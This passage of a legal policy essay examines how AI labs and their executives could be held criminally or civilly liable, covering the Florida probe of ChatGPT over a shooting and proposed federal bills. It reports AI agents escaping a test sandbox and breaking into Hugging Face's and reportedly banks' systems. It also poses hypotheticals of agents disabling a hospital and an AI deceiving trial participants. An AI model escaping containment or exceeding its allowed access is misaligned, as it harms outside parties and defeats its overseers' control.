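The doctrine determines which people are guilty when a company commits a crime, but a statute has to define the crime. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, for example, makes it a misdemeanour for "any person" to ship adulterated food. No equivalent statute covers AI in general. California's 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports imposes civil penalties on the developer. AI software sold to diagnose or treat disease is a narrow exception, because it can count as a medical device under the Act under which Dotterweich was convicted. The head of a company selling such a device is already exposed to the same liability as Park.

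A legislature could fill the gap by making it an offence to test a dangerous model without specified safeguards. In Florida, Attorney General Uthmeier wants new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). But courts might not apply the responsible corporate officer doctrine to a serious new felony. Kelley Drye's *Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* notes that courts originally applied it only where Congress had said nothing about intent, the sentence was light, and the matter involved public health and safety. AI safety plausibly counts as a matter of public health and safety, but a ten-year sentence would not be light.

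The constitutional objection to the doctrine is that the state should not imprison people without proving a guilty mind. *The Trial of Joseph Dotterweich* (Lerner 2017) describes the case as strict liability for a strict liability offence. Shipping bad drugs was an offence even if nobody at the company knew they were bad, and the jury could convict Dotterweich without proof that he knew about the shipments. Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting in 1943, thought Congress would have to say plainly that it wanted this kind of liability. In a petition to the Supreme Court, posted by the FDA Law Blog, the DeCosters also argued that the doctrine fails to give people fair warning of what is forbidden. The Court declined to hear their case in 2017, so it has never decided whether someone can go to prison on this basis.

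Even the judges who upheld the sentences did not fully agree on why. One of them, Raymond Gruender, upheld them because he thought the DeCosters had been negligent. In an article reproduced by the Cato Institute, Ilya Shapiro, who then worked there and had co-written a brief supporting the DeCosters, complained that the court had "hedged that issue a bit". He wanted a clear rule that prison requires a high level of intent. In the same article, Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents people sickened by food, called the outcome fair given that 2,000 people had fallen ill.

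The best argument for the *Park* doctrine is that it removes executives' incentive to stay ignorant. If guilt depends on knowledge, a chief executive has a reason to avoid the safety team's reports, but under *Park* ignorance is not a defence. A short maximum sentence, combined with a defence for executives who took serious precautions, would keep most of that benefit and would probably survive a constitutional challenge.

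### Endangerment and manslaughter

Until legislatures act, prosecutors have to work with general offences, most of which require proof of what the defendant knew or intended.

| Offence | Mental state | Hardest element to prove against an executive |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless endangerment | Recklessness | That the decision put people, and not just data, in danger |
| Involuntary manslaughter | Recklessness or criminal negligence, depending on the state | That the executive's decision caused a particular death |
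| Aiding another's crime | Usually intent that the crime succeed | That the executive knew of the crime at all |
| Computer intrusion (federal) | Intentional access without authorisation | That a human meant the agents to break in |

Reckless endangerment is the crime closest to Baker's example of the drunk driver because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. The defendant must consciously disregard a substantial and unjustified risk of death or injury to someone else. In Arizona the risk must be of "imminent death or physical injury", which would exclude the Hugging Face intrusion because it threatened code and credentials. An intrusion by agents into a hospital's systems might qualify. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has no general crime of reckless endangerment.

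Proving that an executive knew of some danger may be the easier part of a prosecution. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit, who said in September that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" and did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. That warning would make it hard for Altman to claim that he had never considered the risk. A prosecutor would still have to connect that general fear to a specific test and show that the risk was unjustified. OpenAI would say that it ran the July tests to learn how dangerous its models were. A jury might well accept that as a good reason to run the tests, though perhaps not to run them so carelessly.

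Involuntary manslaughter requires a death, so suppose that a patient died because of Fenwick AI, the imaginary lab whose agents escaped three times before disabling a hospital's computers. In California, prosecutors would have to prove that its chief executive, Priya Nair, was criminally negligent, meaning that she departed so far from ordinary care as to show disregard for human life. They would not have to prove that she foresaw the death, only that a reasonable person in her position would have.

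Two older cases suggest how a court might treat Nair. Barnett Welansky controlled the Cocoanut Grove, a Boston nightclub where a fire killed hundreds of people in 1942, many of them trapped behind locked or obstructed exits. He was in hospital that night, but Massachusetts's highest court upheld his manslaughter conviction because he was responsible for the conditions in the club. Nair's absence from the test would not be a defence either. But in 1980 New York's highest court dismissed homicide charges against the chewing-gum maker Warner-Lambert and several of its staff over an explosion that killed six workers. An insurer had warned the company about explosive dust, but prosecutors could not show that the defendants should have foreseen what set it off. Nair's lawyers would rely on that case if Fenwick's agents escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew existed. Prosecutors would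 reply that after three escapes she should have expected a fourth, even if nobody knew about the flaw.

Prosecuting a lab's leader over a suicide that followed conversations with a chatbot would be harder still. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for urging her boyfriend by phone and text to kill himself, so words alone can be enough for a conviction. But Carter knew her boyfriend and knew what he was doing. Altman wrote none of ChatGPT's messages to Adam Raine, and nobody alleges that he read them.

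England's offence of gross negligence manslaughter applies a similar test and carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an anaesthetist failed for several minutes to notice that a patient's breathing tube had disconnected. The House of Lords held that defendants are guilty if they owed the victim a duty of care and caused the death by breaching it so badly that a jury considers the breach criminal. Later courts added that a reasonable person who knew what the defendant knew must have been able to foresee a serious and obvious risk of death, even if the defendant did not. Company directors have gone to prison for this crime. Peter Kite, the managing director of an outdoor activities company, was sentenced to three years, later reduced to two, after four teenagers died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993. Former instructors had written to him about poor safety.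 Kite ran a small firm and received the warning himself. It would be much harder to prove what the head of a large AI lab knew about one test among many.

### The Florida State University shooting

Florida is testing the theory that an AI company can be guilty of aiding a user's crime. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed Tiru Chabba and Robert Morales and wounded at least five other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and are seeking the death penalty. He has pleaded not guilty, according to Tech Times. News From The States reports that Ikner had asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest and how many victims it took to attract media attention.

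Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026. His legal theory relies on a Florida law that treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as equally guilty of it (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). He said his prosecutors had told him that if a person had been on the other end of the screen, they would charge that person with murder.

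That comparison leaves out intent, the hardest element to prove. Florida courts generally require proof that the helper intended the crime to happen, and a human adviser would have read Ikner's questions and might have guessed their purpose. Uthmeier concedes that ChatGPT is not a legal person, so prosecutors need a human whose state of mind they can prove. He has not publicly alleged that anyone at OpenAI read the conversation before the shooting. OpenAI denies that even the chatbot culpably helped Ikner. Its spokesperson Kate Waters said it had given factual answers available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity", according to Associated Press' *Florida's attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

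Prosecutors could argue that OpenAI's leaders knew some users would plan violence. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case brought by relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul. It held unanimously that social media companies did not aid the attack merely by knowing the group used their services and doing too little to stop it. The ruling does not bind Florida's criminal courts, but its reasoning draws on the criminal law of aiding and abetting, and Altman's lawyers would surely cite it.

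OpenAI staff came closer to having actual knowledge in the case of a February 2026 shooting in British Columbia, which killed eight people. The company's systems had flagged the suspect's account months earlier, and staff considered telling the police, according to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The company decided not to. An employee who took part in that decision knew something about a particular user, but failing to report a suspicion is very different from wanting a massacre and is not usually a crime in itself.

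It is unclear whether Uthmeier is pursuing any individual. He announced an investigation of the company, and Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) described him as considering corporate criminal liability. But he also said he would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and that people must be held accountable if they knew the danger and put profit first. He subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on threats and crime reporting, and charts of its executives and senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. Those charts would help him identify suspects, though investigators routinely request them to find witnesses.

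What someone "should have done" is a question of negligence, and negligence is not enough to prove aiding and abetting. It is closer to Florida's manslaughter statute, which covers killings caused by "culpable negligence". Under that theory, prosecutors would not have to prove that an executive wanted the shooting, but they would have to prove that the executive's choices caused the deaths, even though a gunman killed the victims deliberately. Mondaq's *Florida weighs criminal liability for developers* predicts that prosecutors will face a substantial burden in showing that OpenAI knew of likely criminal use or consciously ignored clear risks. It describes New Mexico's verdict against Meta as somewhat encouraging for prosecutors, but that was a civil case with a lower standard of proof.

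No charges against OpenAI or anyone who works there had been reported by early December 2026. Ikner's trial, once set for October, is now due to begin on 8 June 2027. His lawyers have asked for everything the state has gathered on OpenAI, including any material that bears on his guilt or punishment, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. This puts Florida in an awkward position, because his lawyers can use any evidence it collects that ChatGPT encouraged or guided Ikner to argue against a death sentence.

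### An attack that nobody ordered

The Hugging Face intrusion at first seems a simpler case, since breaking into another company's computers is plainly a federal crime when a person does it. The damage would be easy to prove. California's complaint counts about 17,600 actions by the agents, and the clean-up took Hugging Face's whole security team two weeks, according to Infobae's *Arizona abrió una investigación penal contra OpenAI por agentes de IA* (2026).

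The main obstacle to prosecution is proving intent. The offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that best fit the intrusion require someone to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to intentionally cause damage. Robert Morris, whose worm Bruce Schneier compared to OpenAI's agents, argued on appeal that he had never meant to do any damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the court held that the law as it then stood required only that he intended the unauthorised access. He was sentenced to probation, community service and a fine. Under that ruling, OpenAI's leaders could not defend themselves by arguing that they meant no harm. But prosecutors would still have to prove that they intended the unauthorised access, which would be harder than it was with Morris. He designed his worm to enter strangers' machines, while OpenAI told its agents to break into test systems,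 and they got out.

Prosecutors might describe the agents as tools. When an adult sends a small child to steal, the law has long treated the adult as the thief, and a federal statute punishes anyone who "willfully causes" another to commit an offence. In both situations, though, the person behind the act wants the crime to happen. The agents' records suggest that they deliberately targeted Hugging Face to find material on their tasks. However, an agent is not a defendant, and no established rule lets a court combine an agent's purpose with a human's ignorance to establish criminal intent.

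Courts do accept one substitute for knowledge, which is wilful blindness. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), people are wilfully blind if they believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid confirming it. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet by late May, but the break-in at Hugging Face did not begin until 11 July. Being warned about internet access is not the same as believing that agents will attack a particular company, and responding carelessly to a warning is not wilful blindness.

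Intent could be easier to prove in later incidents because everyone at OpenAI now knows that its agents can attack outsiders. California alleges that a test in September ran for two hours after OpenAI's systems detected an escape. If someone learned during such a period that an agent was inside another party's computers and chose to let it continue, a prosecutor could plausibly argue intent. That person would more likely be an on-call engineer than the chief executive.

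State laws may be more flexible. On 18 November 2026 Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said she had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She said her office was examining whether there were ongoing violations of state law. The alleged infiltration resembles one of the disasters Baker had imagined two months earlier. Mayes did not name the other companies or the banks, and Infobae noted that no public information described what the agents had done or showed that any customers were affected. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. No charges had been reported by early December, and Mayes had not publicly identified any executive as a target.

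In August, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, opened an investigation into both OpenAI and Sam Altman over an AI data breach (Priest, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The announcement's title does not call the investigation criminal.

Press accounts of the Arizona inquiry do not specify which law Mayes has in mind, but one possibility is the state's computer-tampering statute, which avoids part of the federal problem. It covers a person who acts without authority and "recklessly" disrupts a computer system or denies its users access. If agents had locked customers out of their accounts, prosecutors would have to show that a particular person consciously disregarded the risk, but not that anyone intended the disruption. They would also have to persuade a court that someone who launches an agent is responsible for what it does without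 permission.

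## The case that the company, not the individual, should answer

No prosecutor has yet said which person at OpenAI caused the Hugging Face intrusion, and it may be that no single person did. Several groups of staff made the choices that led to it, from running the tests with safeguards off to resuming them in July. A different choice at almost any point might have prevented the attack, but each choice they made may have been defensible given what they knew at the time. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that complex, tightly linked systems will sometimes fail this way, when small faults combine in ways nobody expected.

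Enterprise liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, regardless of who inside it was at fault, so a court does not have to identify the culprit. The company then has a reason to find out what went wrong, and it knows far better than a court whom to retrain or fire.

### How personal liability can backfire

Economists who study liability usually start with the company's liability. Reinier Kraakman set out much of the reasoning in *Corporate Liability Strategies and the Costs of Legal Controls* (1984). A company can spread a large loss over thousands of shareholders, but a manager who faces ruin will want more pay and insurance, or will turn down risks worth taking. Suppose Fenwick AI's chief executive, Priya Nair, can release a medical model worth $1 billion to patients, but doing so carries a 1% chance of a $20 million judgment against her, an expected loss of $200,000. If her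 bonus for the release is $100,000, she will hold the model back to avoid a net expected loss of $100,000, and patients will lose the $1 billion benefit.

Hindsight makes this worse, because a jury looking back at a catastrophe could easily find an executive negligent even if the tests had been reasonable. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers whether a city should pay for flood precautions. Three quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. Others heard the same evidence as jurors after a flood, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precautions.

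Personal liability may also drive careful people out of senior posts, since those who worry about losing their homes are probably more cautious. The evidence for this is mixed. James Linck, Jeffry Netter and Tina Yang (2009) studied company boards after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and other reforms. They found that premiums for directors' and officers' insurance doubled, directors' pay rose, and serving executives became less likely to join other companies' boards. But boards also grew, so companies could still fill the seats by paying more. A frontier lab can afford to do the same, though money may not attract a good head of safety if the job involves collecting warnings that a prosecutor could later use as evidence.

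The objection about candour has more direct support. Florida and Texas quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark about AI ending the world in their complaints against him, and lawyers advising other chief executives will have noticed. Aviation regulators have long accepted that people report more when it is safer to do so. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

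Suing only the company can still discourage candour. California did not sue OpenAI's executives, but its complaint uses the count of losses of control that the company reportedly supplied. Jennifer Arlen showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that a company may monitor its staff less if what it finds will increase its own punishment. She and Kraakman later proposed lower penalties for companies that look for wrongdoing and report it. Legislators could also lower penalties for executives who do so, so the need for candour is a stronger reason to reward disclosure than to exempt individuals.

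### Strict liability for the developer

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has developed the most detailed proposal for holding AI companies liable. He argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that AI developers take risks whose costs fall mostly on other people, and that the law should make them bear those costs. His plan would work without lawsuits against executives, though he does not argue against such suits.

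The first part is strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm even if it was careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law already imposes strict liability on activities that are uncommon and very dangerous even when done carefully. OpenAI could answer that a product with hundreds of millions of users is not uncommon, though only a few companies train frontier models.

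The change would make a large difference to plaintiffs. Adam Raine's parents would not have to prove that one week of testing was too short or that Altman overruled anyone, though they would still have to prove that ChatGPT caused their son's death.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, whose article Weil was answering, worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. Weil replies that it discourages a project only when the risks outweigh the benefits, and that governments can subsidise benefits developers can't charge for. He also thinks it would produce better safety research. A negligence rule requires developers only to follow established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Strict liability gives a company a reason to look for new precautions, because the company must pay for harm even if it followed the established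 ones.

The European Union has adopted a milder version. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not prove carelessness. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant can sue the manufacturer of the product or of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, and in some cases a distributor or online marketplace. The directive does not make executives liable merely because of their position, though national laws on fault still apply to individuals.

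The directive has gaps that matter for frontier AI. Only natural persons can claim, so Hugging Face could not. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it never put on the market or into service, which would probably exclude an unreleased research model that escaped from a test. The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence.

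### Harm larger than the company

Company liability of any kind is less effective when the harm exceeds what the company is worth, because a defendant who can't pay for the whole harm has too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article.

Suppose a lab worth $850 billion, roughly the value that Florida's complaint gives OpenAI, can spend $5 billion on a precaution that would cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

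| Who stands to lose | The most they can lose | Value of the precaution to them | Worth $5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $10 trillion | $10 billion | Yes |
| The company | $850 billion | $0.85 billion | No |
| The company and an executive with a separate $30 billion | $880 billion | $0.88 billion | No |

The company would save $4.15 billion, on average, by skipping a precaution whose benefit to society is twice its price. The precaution would pay for itself only if the company had about $5 trillion at stake.

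Damages against an executive barely change the result. The $30 billion in the last row is about what Greg Brockman said his OpenAI stake was worth, and taking that much from one person adds only $30 million to the value of the precaution. Even $30 million overstates the effect, because founders hold much of their wealth in the company's own shares. A catastrophe that bankrupted the company would make those shares worthless before any plaintiff could collect them. Insurance or indemnification would reduce the personal threat further.

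### Charging for near misses

Weil would collect the money before the catastrophe by letting juries award punitive damages when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of compensation. The Hugging Face intrusion is an obvious candidate for such an award because it involved alarming conduct but did only modest damage.

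The punitive award Weil proposes faces two obstacles under current law. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which Weil concedes plaintiffs could seldom prove. His award is also 200 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple will satisfy due process. At nine times compensation, the participants would share $90 million instead of $2 billion. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could relax the recklessness requirement, but they can't relax the limit on the size of the award, because it comes from the Constitution.

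The jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen. Weil answers that regulators must make the same estimate, and that a jury makes it later, with new evidence from the system's failure. That is true, but the flood experiment suggests that jurors who have just heard about a failure will overestimate the danger.

The plan also depends on near misses being fairly common. If a near miss were certain to come first, a court could charge the lab in the table for the whole $10 billion risk by awarding $10 billion. If only 10% of such risks led to a near miss and a successful suit, the award would have to be $100 billion, which the lab could still pay. If fewer than about 1.2% did, the award would exceed the company's value and the original problem would return. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely. He has also acknowledged, in a reply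 to readers, that it might lead companies to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore allow the extra damages only where the best precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger one.

The remaining part is compulsory insurance, with the required cover rising as models become more dangerous. A developer would need either a policy or enough capital of its own to deploy a model. An insurer has money at stake and no product to launch, so it might be more cautious than the lab. But no insurer could cover $10 trillion. The reinsurer Swiss Re put the world's insured losses from all natural catastrophes in 2024 at $137 billion, and Anthropic has told investors that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Requiring cover for the full harm would amount to a ban, while a lower limit would leave the largest risks uninsured.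 A requirement that began at deployment also would not have applied to the July intrusion, which happened during testing.

Weil rejects the usual compromise, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That law requires nuclear operators to insure themselves up to a limit and leaves the public with most of the risk above it. He argues that this arrangement makes sense for compensating victims but removes the incentive to prevent the disasters that matter most.

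### What prison or a ban could add

The economists' case for company liability assumes that the company will discipline its managers. At some AI companies, nobody can easily do so. Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, and OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within five days. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1993 that even a company willing to punish an employee can do little more than dismiss them and impose financial penalties, so the state may need to add fines or imprisonment.

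Suppose Nair owns 0.1% of a lab worth $850 billion. The $5 billion precaution would cost her $5 million through her shares. Because it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by only one in a thousand, it would protect just $850,000 of their expected value. Skipping it makes her $4.15 million better off on average. If she could go to prison only after a catastrophe, the threat would change her mind only if she dreaded prison as much as losing $4.15 billion. She might, but a founder with 10% of the shares would have to dread it a hundred times as much. Either might also doubt that courts would still be holding trials after a $10 trillion disaster.

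The threat is far stronger if the offence is skipping the precaution. With a one-in-five chance of conviction, prison would only have to be as bad for Nair as losing about $21 million to be a deterrent, and a long ban from running an AI company might be enough. A fine on the company could have the same effect, but it would have to be about $21 billion. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would impose fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation of its safety rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). One violation lasting a year would cost at most $365 million.

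These figures support penalising individuals for breaking a clear rule about precautions. They give much less support to suing executives for damages after a disaster, as critics of personal liability rightly argue. The threat of prison also brings back the danger of excessive caution in its most severe form, because Nair could be too frightened to release a useful model whose wider benefits would go to others.

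### The Illinois shield and its critics

Some proposals would protect companies as well. Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 in February 2026 to limit developers' liability for "critical harms". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* defined these as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

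Under the bill, a developer that had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before release, would have been liable only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could also have qualified for this protection by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements for such models or to testing by a federal agency. The Raines' suit would have been unaffected, because the bill covered only mass harm. The threshold was strange, because 99 people seriously injured by a rogue agent could have sued for ordinary negligence, but if there were 100, all of them would have had to prove at least recklessness. The bill did not mention executives, but it defined a developer as a "person or organization" that had trained a frontier model or initiated its training, so a chief executive who ordered a training run might also have claimed the protection.

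OpenAI backed the bill, saying that it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when the activity is highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would gain almost total protection from liability for the most extreme events in return for a weak publishing requirement. According to his own analysis, companies already have too little reason to prevent harms that exceed the company's value. The bill would have further weakened their incentive to prevent those harms.

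In May OpenAI changed its position. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said OpenAI had supported the bill for other reasons and stayed silent on that provision. The bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". The bill never left committee, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records its return to the Assignments Committee on 22 May.

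Illinois instead adopted a bill that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, requires large developers to write plans for reducing risk and have independent audits every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). State officials enforce the act, and it gives injured people no new right to sue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

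### Federal proposals

Congress could narrow liability in every state, because a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. The White House asked it to do so in March 2026. Its framework would bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their products, according to PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations*. This would directly affect Florida's attempt to hold OpenAI responsible for the university shooting, but it is less clear how it would apply to an attack by OpenAI's own agents. Lawyers disagree about how far the protection would go. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) describes a shield against lawsuits, while Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* notes that the framework stops short of full immunity because it preserves generally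 applicable state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. As introduced in July, it would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. It would preserve generally applicable laws, which should leave ordinary negligence claims intact, though the summary does not mention them by name. On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed letting stricter state laws survive as well, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text does shield licensed outside assessors from suits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). Few firms might accept the work without that protection, but it also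 removes a defendant who could help pay damages too large for the lab.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws. They had not published any text, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), so it was unclear whether the override would apply to injury claims.

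A broad federal shield now looks unlikely. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and in November 2026 Democrats won both chambers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A month before the election, one House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Grande (2026) in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

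## The case for new laws that name executives

Punishing an executive for skipping a precaution works only if the law specifies the precaution and who had to take it. American law on frontier AI mostly specifies neither. Supporters of new statutes accept that accidents usually result from many people's decisions, and that juries judge those decisions with hindsight. They want legislatures to address both problems in advance by assigning each safety duty to a named person or post and setting a penalty for neglecting it.

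Hacking law gives supporters of new laws their best example of a gap in existing law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that the reports on the Hugging Face intrusion would read like an indictment with a confession in it if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), which includes Ohm's remark, also reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring such a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as it stands. Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told CyberScoop that after several such attacks no lab can claim ignorance of what its agents can do, though that is not the same as knowing about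 a particular break-in.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on 1 October 2026 that would base liability on a duty to take care instead of guilty intent. It covers developers, who build AI agents, and operators, who run them. An operator could be an ordinary business that gives a purchased agent access to its accounts. OpenAI would probably have been both in July, since it was running agents it had built.

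MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* summarises a newspaper article in which Hawley outlined the plan before announcing the bill. Under that plan, prosecutors could charge companies that know their agents are capable of crimes and fail to create reasonable safeguards. The bill as announced would go further, according to MeriTalk, by making a developer criminally and civilly liable if it knew "or had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities and lacked reasonable safeguards. Having reason to know is a negligence standard, which is unusual for a serious crime.

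The new bill would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage or loss. This wording describes the software as reckless, so a court would have to decide what it means for software to disregard a risk. The version in Hawley's article makes more sense, since it would punish users who deploy agents recklessly. The existing Act has an offence of recklessly causing damage, with a maximum of five years in prison for a first conviction, but it applies only to someone who broke in intentionally. The new bill appears to remove that condition.

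Under the developer's duty, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents could hack, because it was measuring how well they hacked. The main question at a trial over the July intrusion would be whether its sandbox was a reasonable safeguard. OpenAI would point to the previously unknown flaws that the agents exploited, and prosecutors would point to the internet access that OpenAI's staff had seen in May. Unless the law or a regulator defined reasonable safeguards in advance, a jury would decide after the damage what they should have been. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that participants at a congressional panel in October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent just because its agent broke the law.

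Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". However, the duties reported by MeriTalk fall on operators and developers, which at a frontier lab ordinarily means the company. To convict an executive, prosecutors would still have to use the usual rules on taking part in a company's crime and prove who decided what. A clause making the chief executive responsible for the safeguards would do more to fulfil Murphy's promise than a longer prison sentence.

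The civil provisions are easier to use. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences. Anyone who loses at least $5,000 can already sue under the existing Act, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. If that right extends to the new offences, a victim such as Hugging Face could sue a developer without proving that anyone intended the developer's agents to break in.

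### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would punish people for building a banned system, even if it harms no one. Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version the next day. An individual who recklessly violated certain provisions would risk fines and up to 20 years in prison, and the bill could bar others from the AI industry for a decade, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

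The bill applies directly to individuals, though it doesn't single out executives. A chief executive who ordered a forbidden training run could go to prison, and perhaps the engineer who started it could too. Prosecutors would need to show that the defendant consciously disregarded the risk of breaking the law, which is much easier than tracing a disaster to one decision.

The rule on pausing development is fairly clear. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that had used at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. An executive can find out that number before a run starts. The permanent ban on superintelligence is vaguer. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of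 tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. Some existing models arguably meet this definition. A defendant facing 20 years in prison would argue that it doesn't give fair warning of what is illegal, and might win.

Neither bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's Republican colleagues at the September hearing mostly worried about falling behind China. OpenAI told Roll Call that it wanted to work with Hawley on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not endorse his bill.

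Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to Lau and colleagues. But President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, and overriding a veto would need votes from about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says there are opportunities for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

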